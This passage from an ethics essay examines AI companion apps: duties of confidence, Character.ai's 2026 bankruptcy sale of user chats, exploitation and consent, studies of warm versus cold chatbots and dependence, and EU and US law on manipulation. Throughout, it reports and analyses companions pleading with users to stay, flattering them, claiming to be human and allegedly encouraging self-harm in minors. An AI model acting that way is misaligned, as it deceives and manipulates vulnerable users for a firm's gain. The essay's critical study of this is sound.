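Such duties can also arise without a professional title. A hairdresser hears many secrets without taking on a doctor's responsibilities. But if he advertised himself as the hairdresser who cares, encouraged clients to talk about their marriages and sold recordings of what they said, he would wrong them even if he never claimed a qualification. Replika uses its slogan to invite trust in the same way. Some companions do claim a professional role. Character.ai hosted "therapist" and "physician" characters, and Baggot mentions chatbots that falsely claimed to be licensed therapists.

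Clinicians face the same temptation as companion makers. A therapist who charges by the session earns more if clients never finish, and professional norms exist partly to stop therapists from prolonging therapy for money. A firm that selects a companion's replies for retention lets the same financial interest determine how long users stay. A good therapist also doesn't ask clients to look after her. If she told a client that she would be lonely without their weekly sessions, her colleagues would see a serious breach, and a companion that pleads with a user to stay is making the same kind of appeal.

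The comparison therefore supports a limited duty. A firm that invites people to confide in its product should keep what they say private, avoid exploiting their attachment, and give them a decent way to leave. The duty is stronger for a companion marketed as providing care than for a role-play app, although people tell role-play characters private things too.

### The sale of Character.ai's chats

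In November 2026, Character.ai's bankruptcy led to a legal dispute over what users had confided in its chatbots. The company had built its product on role-play that could last for months and had stored every exchange, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains. It proposed to sell that archive along with the rest of the platform.

The most detailed description of the archive is in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The archive covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if it had flagged that user. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists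 or doctors. Yet the company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the first bidder to be named, was registered in Delaware on 13 November. Character.ai chose its offer as the opening bid the next day. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. An earlier draft contract had omitted all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In a later article, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) added that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

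On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected in court. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.ai's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the chats. They asked the court to reject the terms and to require that any sale exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. Oregon's attorney general said people had "poured their most private moments into this app" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). Maryland's attorney general said in a statement that children had "trusted these chatbots with their innermost thoughts" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

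Character.ai announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that Smirks and Pangs had won with a much higher bid, and denied that this was a sale "to a data buyer". It said the new owner would run the app and receive users' information so that users could keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts belonging to under-18s would not be transferred. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. A venture fund, Octave Fund I, owns the buyer, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

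The company's argument about continuity is reasonable, since someone who has talked to one character for two years might be more upset to lose that history than to learn that another firm now holds it. Leaving out minors' accounts also met one of the states' main demands. But a new owner doesn't need to be free to resell chats or ignore deletion requests in order to run the app. The announcement describes the buyer as "committed" to high privacy standards, which is weaker than a condition a court could enforce.

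Character.ai's chats went up for sale because the company ran out of money. Nothing in these reports suggests that it encouraged users to confide so that it could sell what they said. Even so, selling the chats without protections would be exploitation on Goodin's account. Users can't take back what they have told a character, and few of them could follow a bankruptcy case in Delaware, let alone contest it. On Wertheimer's account, the complaint would be that the company had changed the bargain after users had kept their side. The accounts of manipulation barely apply here, because a firm can sell a user's old conversations without influencing her decisions.

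### If the price and terms are fair

Defenders of companions can reply that selling people what they need isn't exploitation, just as a baker doesn't exploit the hungry by selling them bread. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by Stanley Benn that supports them. For Benn, a person is exploited only if she has no reasonable alternative and what she gets is out of proportion to what she pays. By this definition, someone who pays a fair price for what she desperately needs isn't exploited.

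Defenders can add that nobody blames a firm for never making a companion. If a lonely person agrees to buy one and benefits from it, it is hard to see how selling it to her could be morally worse than not selling it. Philosophers call this the nonworseness claim, and it is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks a beneficial deal can be exploitation.

The claim is more persuasive about the decision to offer a companion than about what happens later. Suppose a hiker finds a man with a broken ankle, helps him halfway down a mountain and then demands the man's watch before going on. The hiker can't excuse this by saying he could have walked past, because by helping he took on a duty to finish the job decently. A firm that has encouraged someone to rely on Luna for two years is in a similar position.

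So the reply is sound, but whether the firm exploits the user then depends on the terms. Fair terms for a companion would keep the price from rising with the user's attachment, and would bar the firm from selling what she confides or using it for marketing without her clear agreement. They would also require proper warning before a character changes or disappears, and most of them would cost an honest firm little.

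The reply also assumes that the need exists independently of the product. A pharmacist who sells headache tablets at a fair price exploits nobody, but if he knows the tablets cause the next day's headache, he is exploiting his customers however little he charges. The charge of exploitation, like the question of benefit, therefore depends partly on whether companions relieve loneliness or prolong it, and for whom.

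### The four cases as exploitation

The hook hardly counts as exploitation for most users, because it works on curiosity, which is barely a weakness, and takes only a minute or two. It becomes exploitation if the firm knows that a particular user can't stop, yet it keeps sending her teasers because she pays by the message. The firm is then profiting from a dependence that it ought to protect her from.

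The companion's plea is exploitative when a firm keeps it to raise revenue, because the firm gains by turning a user's concern for others against her. Goodin, Sample and Wood would probably object, whatever the subscription costs. Wertheimer's account gives less reason to object unless the plea also gets her to pay more than the companion is worth. If the model learned the plea from romantic fiction and the firm gains nothing from it, nobody is exploiting her, though she may feel just as guilty.

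Whether the firm exploits the user of the warm companion depends more on the terms it offers than on the companion's messages. On Wertheimer's account, selling good company at a modest price to someone who wants it is not exploitation. But tuning the companion for subscriptions tends to produce the dependence that makes exploitation possible. The firm begins to exploit the user if it charges her more because she is attached, sells what she told Luna, or sees that she is withdrawing from other people and changes nothing. On Wood's account, the firm may be exploiting her even if it does none of these things, provided her loneliness is what keeps her paying.

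The comparison companion's flat fee and its use of later judgements remove some of the temptation to exploit users. But its users may become just as attached and confide just as much, which would give its maker the same power over them. If the maker fails, a buyer could acquire the chats and start tuning the companion to increase subscriptions. Terms that also bind later owners would therefore protect users better than the maker's good intentions.

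## Consent, enjoyment and benefit as defences

The widower who pays $300 a month for his companion knows what he is buying. Users of ordinary companions could similarly say that they accepted the terms, like talking to Luna, feel less lonely afterwards, and are free to spend their evenings as they choose. The defences of consent and liberty appeal to the user's right to choose, whatever the outcome, while those of enjoyment and benefit depend on how companions affect people.

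### What users agree to

In medical ethics, a patient gives informed consent when she is capable of making the decision, understands what her doctor has told her about the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and agrees voluntarily. She can also change her mind. Her consent allows the doctor to perform an operation that would otherwise be an assault.

Most medical ethicists think manipulation can make consent invalid. If a surgeon gets a signature by hiding a safer treatment, the surgeon has in effect made the patient's decision. Ethicists agree much less about which influences count as manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to put one of them first. Ethicists still dispute whether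 a surgeon who picks the encouraging version to get consent is manipulating the patient.

Appealing to consent can therefore be circular. The defender says that users have no complaint because they agreed, and the critic says that their agreement doesn't count because the firm manipulated them. But a user normally accepts the terms before she starts talking to Luna, so neither the hook nor the plea can have distorted that decision. Her consent to use the app may be valid, but we still have to ask what it covers.

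People can consent to manipulation, as a runner does when she hires a coach to shame her out of bed. A user who turned on a setting that let her companion beg her to stay would have little reason to complain when it did. Accepting an app's general terms doesn't give the same consent, because a user who agrees to chat with a companion hasn't agreed to every method of keeping her in the conversation.

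Dependence that develops later is a harder problem. A patient can validly accept a painkiller after her doctor warns her that some people become dependent on it, and a companion's maker could give a similar warning. But accepting that risk doesn't give anyone permission to profit from the dependence. A doctor who saw that the patient had become dependent and kept prescribing because repeat visits pay well would wrong her despite the warning. Her original consent also loses force as stopping becomes harder, because the freedom to stop was part of what made agreeing reasonable.

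Doctors review long-term prescriptions. A companion app could similarly show a user after three months how many hours she has spent on it and ask whether she wants to keep the same settings. Her answer would be better informed than the one she gave at sign-up, though by then the companion might have changed what she wants.

### Liking it and wanting more

A defender can argue that if people stay with a companion because they enjoy it, a firm that selects for long conversations is just selecting for enjoyment, and that novelists don't have to prove their books make readers healthier. In De Freitas's experiments, expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer after saying goodbye, which counts against this defence for those minutes. A month-long trial makes it possible to compare enjoyment with the wish to continue over a longer period.

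For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They varied how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own, confided in the user and showed interest in the user's life.

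They did this by altering the model's internal calculations. At each of its layers, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, to find a list *v* that makes the first kind more likely when added at a particular layer. If *h* is what the model would normally compute there, the altered model uses

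*h* + λ*v*.

With λ at 1 the chatbot is very warm, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a manner set by written instructions, but this chatbot kept its manner when the researchers simulated such attempts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five λ settings from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

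This is how people assigned to the warm settings (λ above 0) differed from those assigned to the cold ones (λ below 0), on scales of 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
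| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Whether AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Whether AI is conscious | +4.9 |

People enjoyed the warm chatbots more than the cold ones, but the difference shrank. The warm chatbots were rated 11 points more engaging in the first session and only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week rose by about two points a week across all settings, and slightly faster in the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it, since a smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less.

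The researchers also classified individual participants. Over the month, about 45% came to both like and want the chatbot more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. That implies rates of roughly 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one, so most of those who showed it with a warm chatbot would have done so with a cold one too. The difference was larger, at one extra person in every 11, between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and those who discussed policy with a cold one.

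"Dependence" may be too strong a word for this. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose a daily routine, and someone can be sorry that a pleasant month is over without relying on the companion. But the trial shows that wanting more of a companion is poor evidence of enjoying it more.

Wanting to continue and enjoying it are both different from being glad afterwards to have continued. At midnight a user may want another reply from Luna and enjoy it, then regret it when her alarm goes off. Someone else may not feel like going to choir practice, yet be glad every week that he went. The closest evidence in this trial is that 93% of participants, whom the researchers paid £12 an hour, agreed at the end that they had enjoyed the study. This suggests that the fading appeal hadn't turned into dislike. A firm that wanted to use enjoyment to defend its product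 could ask users the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed.

The firm would also need to ask users more than once. Since people overrate warmth at first, a firm that relies on reactions to a single conversation will make its companion warmer than users would choose after a month. The moderately warm setting (λ = 0.5) did best on engagement and attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that setting, at about 0.28.

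### Are users better off?

The best evidence for a benefit concerns short-term loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues ran the six studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that lonely people used the app and felt better for it. The first two studies looked for mentions of loneliness in real conversations and app reviews. In the third, participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching videos online or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos. Participants had expected it to help less than it did.

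In the fourth study, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The fifth compared a companion that expressed empathy with a plain assistant and a very limited chatbot. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did. De Freitas and colleagues registered their experiments in advance and published the data, so they are less likely to have picked out flattering results.

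The person in the third study was a stranger, so the comparison is modest. De Freitas also describes a study in which some people texted a companion every day and others texted another participant, picked at random. Loneliness fell further among those who texted a person. That comparison was uneven too, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

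The benefit is harder to find over a month. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into separate scores for emotional and social health. Warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health, with a tiny margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations and could be due to chance. Warm chatbots left people in a better mood after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month.

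People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single session, the policy group had improved and the personal group hadn't changed. So the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-session and month-long studies.

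These results are compatible with short-term relief, just as a hot bath can ease a bad back every evening without improving it over a month. The participants were a cross-section of adults, most of whom were not especially lonely, so the average could hide a benefit to the few who were.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

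People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had scored near the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but the adjustment can't rule out that some people became lonelier during the month and turned to the chatbot as a result, for example after a relationship ended in the second week.

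The study randomly assigned the type of voice but not the amount of use. People with the engaging voice spent the most time, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text users, but they were less dependent than text users who spent the same time. This advantage disappeared at high levels of use. The result still helps defenders, because it counts against assuming that any feature that lengthens conversations must also create dependence.

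### Who gets into difficulty

Averages from trials reveal little about the people who struggle most, so other researchers have looked at what users write. Nguyen, Li and colleagues studied 114 Character.ai and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults, leaving out pure role-play (*From Reliance to Overreliance*, 2026). They distinguish relying on a companion for emotional support, which can be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgement. Signs of overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations but in about a tenth of users' messages. Visible harm, such as damage to the user's relationships, appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

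The gap between 63% and 10.5% suggests that most people who show such signs aren't obviously harmed, though transcripts don't record everything that happens to them. Nguyen and colleagues also found that freely available language models could detect 12 of the 14 types of overreliant behaviour reasonably well, so firms could screen their transcripts for it.

Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, searched 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. Romantic partners were associated with using the companion to manage mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life and relationships was most common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), although these roles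 seem much more practical.

A coach may disrupt people's lives, but people whose lives are already in disarray may also be more likely to look for a coach. Agarwal and colleagues inferred addiction from posts rather than diagnosing it, and people who post about their companions aren't typical users. They also counted slightly more benefits (11,245) than harms (10,852), which is consistent with many users experiencing both.

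Showing that a companion is better than none would justify offering companions, but not tuning them for engagement. To justify the tuning, a firm would have to show that a companion tuned for engagement does users at least as much good as one that isn't. None of these studies tests this. Kirk's trial comes closest because it compared different amounts of warmth, and the extra warmth increased attachment without improving health.

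### Why a benefit may not be enough

If a firm did show that its users were better off, that would answer the complaint that manipulation harms people, but there are other explanations of why manipulation is wrong. One is the loss of autonomy that Susser and colleagues describe. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts this explanation because a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and because autonomous people welcome some manipulation, most obviously in courtship. A defender of the autonomy view can reply that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve what they have chosen for themselves.

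Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills writes that they are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. This fits a firm that ranks replies by how long people stay. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own purposes. He thinks this is true even of someone who manipulates you for your own good, because the manipulator has still decided for you that you will reach your goal.

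Sophie Gibert rejects all these explanations. She holds that manipulation is never wrong in itself and that every wrongful case infringes some other right. A critic who accepts this would have to say which right the hook or the plea infringes.

The debate about nudges shows why benefit doesn't settle whether an influence is manipulative. A nudge subtly steers people towards a better choice while leaving them free to choose otherwise, as when the surgeon talks about survival rates. Even if the operation is best for the patient, people still argue about whether the surgeon should have steered her, so the objection can't be only about harm.

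Defenders of nudges reply that some influence is unavoidable. The surgeon must put one number first, and a companion must have some degree of warmth. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview. His carriage is so crowded that he can't help bumping into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He had to bump into someone, but that doesn't excuse what he did to his rival. Similarly, a firm can't avoid choosing how warm its companion is, but it still has to justify its reasons for the level it chooses.

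Harm makes manipulation worse, and a large benefit might outweigh a small wrong. But Cass Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a reason to be wary of such calculations, even for someone who cares only about welfare. Manipulation replaces a person's choice with an outsider's, and she probably knows more about her own life than the outsider does. That gap in knowledge is smaller with companions than with most products, because a user may well have told her companion, Luna, about her early shift. If the firm knows about the shift and keeps her up anyway, it can't use ignorance as an excuse.

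### Adults may spend their time as they like

A woman who talks to Luna for three hours every evening hurts nobody else and owes nobody an explanation. Critics who say she is being manipulated may simply dislike how she lives. The writer Sarah Skwire makes a similar complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call many sales practices manipulative. Skwire suspects that they see manipulation wherever consumers make choices the economists find irrational. An accusation meant to protect people's autonomy can then become a way of dismissing their choices, especially those of people with less money or status.

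Users' enjoyment of a chatbot is a good objection to the argument that someone must have tricked a woman who spends two hours a day with one. That much use may suit her very well. Critics should instead look at what the firm did, such as which replies it kept and whether it knew why they worked.

Users' freedom to spend time with a companion doesn't entitle the firm to have it plead with them to stay, just as a person's right to spend an evening in a casino doesn't entitle the casino to hide the exits. Anyone who cares about users' freedom to stay should care just as much about their freedom to leave, and these pleas make leaving harder. If firms stopped using them, adults could still spend as much time with companions as they do now.

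### If manipulation is not usually bad

The defences so far assume that a charge of manipulation needs an answer, which Cohen (2025) doubts in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. The book's opening chapter, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), describes an ordinary morning in which you manipulate yourself by setting your alarm clock ten minutes fast, and your daughter by telling her that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up. Cohen also lists web design that keeps people on a page. Engagement optimisation would easily count as manipulation on this view, but so would a good deal of harmless behaviour.

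Cohen thinks attempts to define manipulation by contrast with rational persuasion fail because the two are so entangled. A friend who gives you sound advice in a kind voice uses both argument and charm. According to *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), such an influence can change gradually until we see it as manipulation, that is, as one person operating another like a machine.

No single feature makes us see an influence as manipulation. Cohen's chapter *Manipulation* (2025) lists ten criteria, none of which is necessary. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation. Games are a similar category, since chess, patience and tag share no one feature that makes them all games.

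Cohen doesn't score cases or weight the criteria, so the scores in the table are only a rough attempt. A test case gets 2 for a criterion it clearly meets, 1 for one it partly meets and 0 for one it doesn't meet. The scores assume that the firm knowingly kept the plea because it reduced churn.

| Criterion | Hook | Plea | Warm companion | Comparison companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to work the person like a mechanism | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
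| Strength of that aim | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets into the person's head | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits a psychological vulnerability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bypasses or subverts rational control | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Is not transparent | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Has unwanted effects on the person | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Serves the influencer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Makes the person a pawn in a larger plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
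| Is unexpected in the situation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 20 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 8 |

Many of these scores are debatable, and the tie between the hook and the warm companion means little. Changing a few scores would probably still leave the plea first and the comparison companion last. The two companions' totals differ because the criteria also cover the makers' aims and whom the selection serves.

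If the model learned a plea from romantic fiction and nobody selected it, the plea would lose its seven points for the firm's aims, plans and gains but would still score 11. Accounts that require an intention would not count it as manipulation. Cohen can call it a less typical case of manipulation, which seems closer to how most people would react.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, because no feature that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Cohen also denies that it is typically bad. It acts as a "social lubricant" by helping people to cooperate and get past shyness or misunderstanding when argument would only make things worse. For example, a host who flatters a nervous guest into joining the conversation is manipulating the guest, but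 this improves the evening. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) adds that manipulation can express respect, as when politeness spares someone's feelings, and that play often involves harmless manipulation.

Some of a companion's charm is of this kind. If Luna's warm greeting helps a shy user talk about his day, it would be unreasonable to object. But a broader definition of manipulation doesn't excuse the bad cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that anyone who uses the word neutrally still has to explain why wrongful manipulation is wrong. Cohen accepts that manipulation is often bad, and the plea has the features that would make it bad, since it deceives or pressures the user for someone else's profit. It also does little of the good that Cohen describes, because it keeps the user from going to bed, while the host's flattery helps the guest get on with other people.

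### Which users the defences cover

Consent and enjoyment are usually enough to answer the charge of manipulation when an adult opens a role-play app for half an hour to quarrel with a jealous vampire. She has asked for drama, and within the story even the vampire's pleading is part of what she came for. The same is true of a user who knows how the firm tunes its companion and, having thought about it, is content.

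A man who lives alone and finds the evenings easier with Luna can reasonably claim to be better off, at least in the short term. It would be wrong to take the companion away from him because other people overuse theirs. But his benefit comes from the company, so it doesn't justify the techniques used to keep him engaged, which he could do without.

The defences are weakest for a user who has tried to cut down and failed. Her consent at sign-up doesn't cover the firm's use of a dependence she developed later, and her long hours don't prove that she enjoys them. The companion may still comfort her somewhat, so cutting her off suddenly could make things worse. Her right to run her own life supports giving her an easy way to use the companion less.

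### Minors

Children and teenagers have to be considered separately because three of the four defences rely on an adult's judgement or on evidence about adults. In medicine, a parent usually has to give permission for a young child's treatment, and doctors also seek the child's own agreement where they can. A parent who lets a child install a chat app hasn't seen the conversations that follow and may not know that the app offers romantic characters. The argument from liberty doesn't extend to children either. John Stuart Mill, its best-known defender, expressly excluded them.

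The evidence of benefit doesn't carry over to teenagers either. Kirk's and Nguyen's teams studied only adults, and the average age in Fang's trial was 40. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support. Some of them may have nobody else to talk to, but we don't know how often the companion helps them.

The worst reported cases involve minors. Nguyen and colleagues describe the lawsuit brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. She alleges that he had withdrawn from his usual activities and thought of a Character.ai character as a romantic partner. *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy*, on the Blog of the APA, describes a Texas lawsuit over an 11-year-old girl who saw explicit content and a 15-year-old autistic boy whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm. These are allegations, and a few cases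 can't establish how common such harm is. But they show what is at stake if a firm waits for better evidence before acting.

Enjoyment still counts for something when the user is a minor. A 13-year-old can have fun with a talking dragon without anyone having to prove that it improves her health. But adults don't usually let a child stay up late just because she is enjoying herself. The Blog of the APA reports that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, offered a "girlfriend" character that its makers had told to act "insanely jealous", and that users as young as twelve could talk to it. An adult might choose such a character as a joke or a fantasy, but a twelve-year-old may have no experience of a real relationship to compare it with.

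## Legal definitions of manipulation

Most laws that apply to AI companions set conditions on how much the influence distorted someone's choice, how much harm it did, or both. A regulator therefore usually has to prove more than a philosopher, who can call a companion's plea manipulative even if it keeps the user awake only a minute longer. The laws require more because a finding of illegal manipulation can lead to heavy fines or take a product off the market.

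### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. One prohibition covers manipulation, and a regulator who wants to apply it to a companion has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
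3. They cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion that falsely claims to be human uses a deceptive technique. The hook and the plea could also meet the first condition if the firm knowingly kept them. The word "purposefully" makes the warm companion harder to cover, since its maker can say it only wanted a pleasant product. For the same reason, a plea that the model learned from romantic fiction may not meet the condition, although the Act's preamble says that nobody need have intended the harm.

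The second condition is harder to meet. An adult who reads "Please don't leave, I need you!" can still make an informed decision to close the app, as most people in De Freitas's experiment soon did. Undeserved agreement is more likely to meet it, because a user who relies on that agreement when deciding whether to leave her job is poorly informed.

A firm's own A/B tests could help prove the third condition, because they show how many more people stay when sent a particular reply. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions, summarised in Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link to the distorted behaviour, so a regulator needn't prove exactly why one user stayed.

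Most companions would escape the ban because they would not meet its fourth condition, significant harm. The hook takes up only a minute or two of a user's time. According to the guidelines, dark patterns can be manipulative techniques under the Act, but only when they are likely to cause significant harm. A suicide would clearly qualify, and a year of lost sleep might too, because harms that build up over time can count.

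Joshua Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* still argues that the ban is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could worsen someone's low mood over months by echoing it in conversations that each seem insignificant. An investigator might then find no single objectionable message, and would have to show that the chatbot caused a decline that might have happened anyway. The studies of loneliness and heavy use have the same difficulty showing causation.

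*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the guidelines don't bind the courts and that authorities have to assess each case on its facts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Act limits small firms to the lower of the two. *Red Lines* also describes enforcement as highly fragmented, so a companion's maker could face different regulators with different priorities.

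### Vulnerability that develops during use

Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. To apply this ban, a regulator needn't identify a manipulative technique, but must still show that the system materially distorted behaviour and that significant harm resulted or was likely. The ban applies much more clearly to a companion that encourages a lonely 13-year-old to stay up all night than to one that does the same to an adult.

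Suppose a healthy woman of 35 with a good job and plenty of friends downloads Luna. She belongs to none of the listed groups. A year later she has stopped seeing her friends and can't sleep without talking to Luna first. She is now easy to exploit, but her age, health and income haven't changed. A lawyer could argue that her isolation is a "social situation", but the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities.

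In the forthcoming article *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) call such weaknesses "emergent vulnerabilities". These arise through the interaction itself, so nobody can fully specify them in advance, whereas the law tends to assume that vulnerable groups are stable and known. Teo and colleagues argue that the AI Act's assumptions about timing and intention also make it a poor fit for companions. They want a theory of harm made for companions that accounts for how firms shape intimate relationships and earn money from them.

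This is a strong objection to relying on fixed groups alone. But to protect each user according to her current state, a firm would need to watch for signs of dependence, which means analysing some very private conversations. Legislators could limit the intrusion by tying the duty to things the firm already measures, such as hours of use or repeated attempts to cancel. They would also need to keep the duty light for ordinary users, since most documented interactions with companions are harmless, as Teo and colleagues point out.

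### Unfair and deceptive practices

Older consumer laws have lower thresholds. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. The pressure must significantly impair her freedom of choice and be likely to lead her to a decision about the product that she wouldn't otherwise have made. Commission guidance from 2021 counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. Undue influence comes close to the pressure account of manipulation, and the definition fits a companion's plea to a user who depends on it. Regulators can also use data protection law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for handling personal data unlawfully and failing to check users' ages.

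In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce laws against unfair and deceptive practices. State laws vary, but under the Commission's influential tests, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires the firm to have acted with intent, so both are useful for challenging replies chosen by software.

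A companion that tells a serious questioner it is human would probably be deceptive. The hook also misleads people, but a court might think an imaginary "one more thing" too trivial to matter. Whether the plea is deceptive depends largely on its audience. A reasonable adult may not believe that Luna will suffer, but when a firm aims a product at children, the Commission asks how a reasonable child would understand it. The warm companion's maker has told no lies, so a regulator would have to argue that it left out an important fact, which is that it tuned how readily Luna agrees with people so that they would stay subscribed. A trial in which users see a clear notice of this could provide evidence that the omission mattered.

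The hardest part of showing unfairness is the injury. The Commission's 1980 policy statement says that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but that emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough. Lost sleep falls between the two. A new user can easily avoid it by closing the app, but someone who has tried and failed to stop can't. The firm would point to the comfort its companion gives, but users would get nearly all of that comfort without the plea to stay.

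### Kentucky's case against Character.ai

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) uses both tests. The complaint, filed on 8 January against the maker of Character.ai and its two founders, is the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky wants an order to stop the alleged practices, the firm's gains from them and $2,000 for each wilful violation.

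In its deception claim, Kentucky alleges that the company presented its app as safe for children while knowing of many harmful conversations. It also alleges that the app's design deceives users into believing that a chatbot is a real person, in order to provoke emotions and steer their behaviour. As evidence, it cites app store reviews and the company's help page, which said that characters are "good at pretending to be real". The company displays a disclaimer in every chat, but Kentucky argues that this is ineffective because characters insist that they are real.

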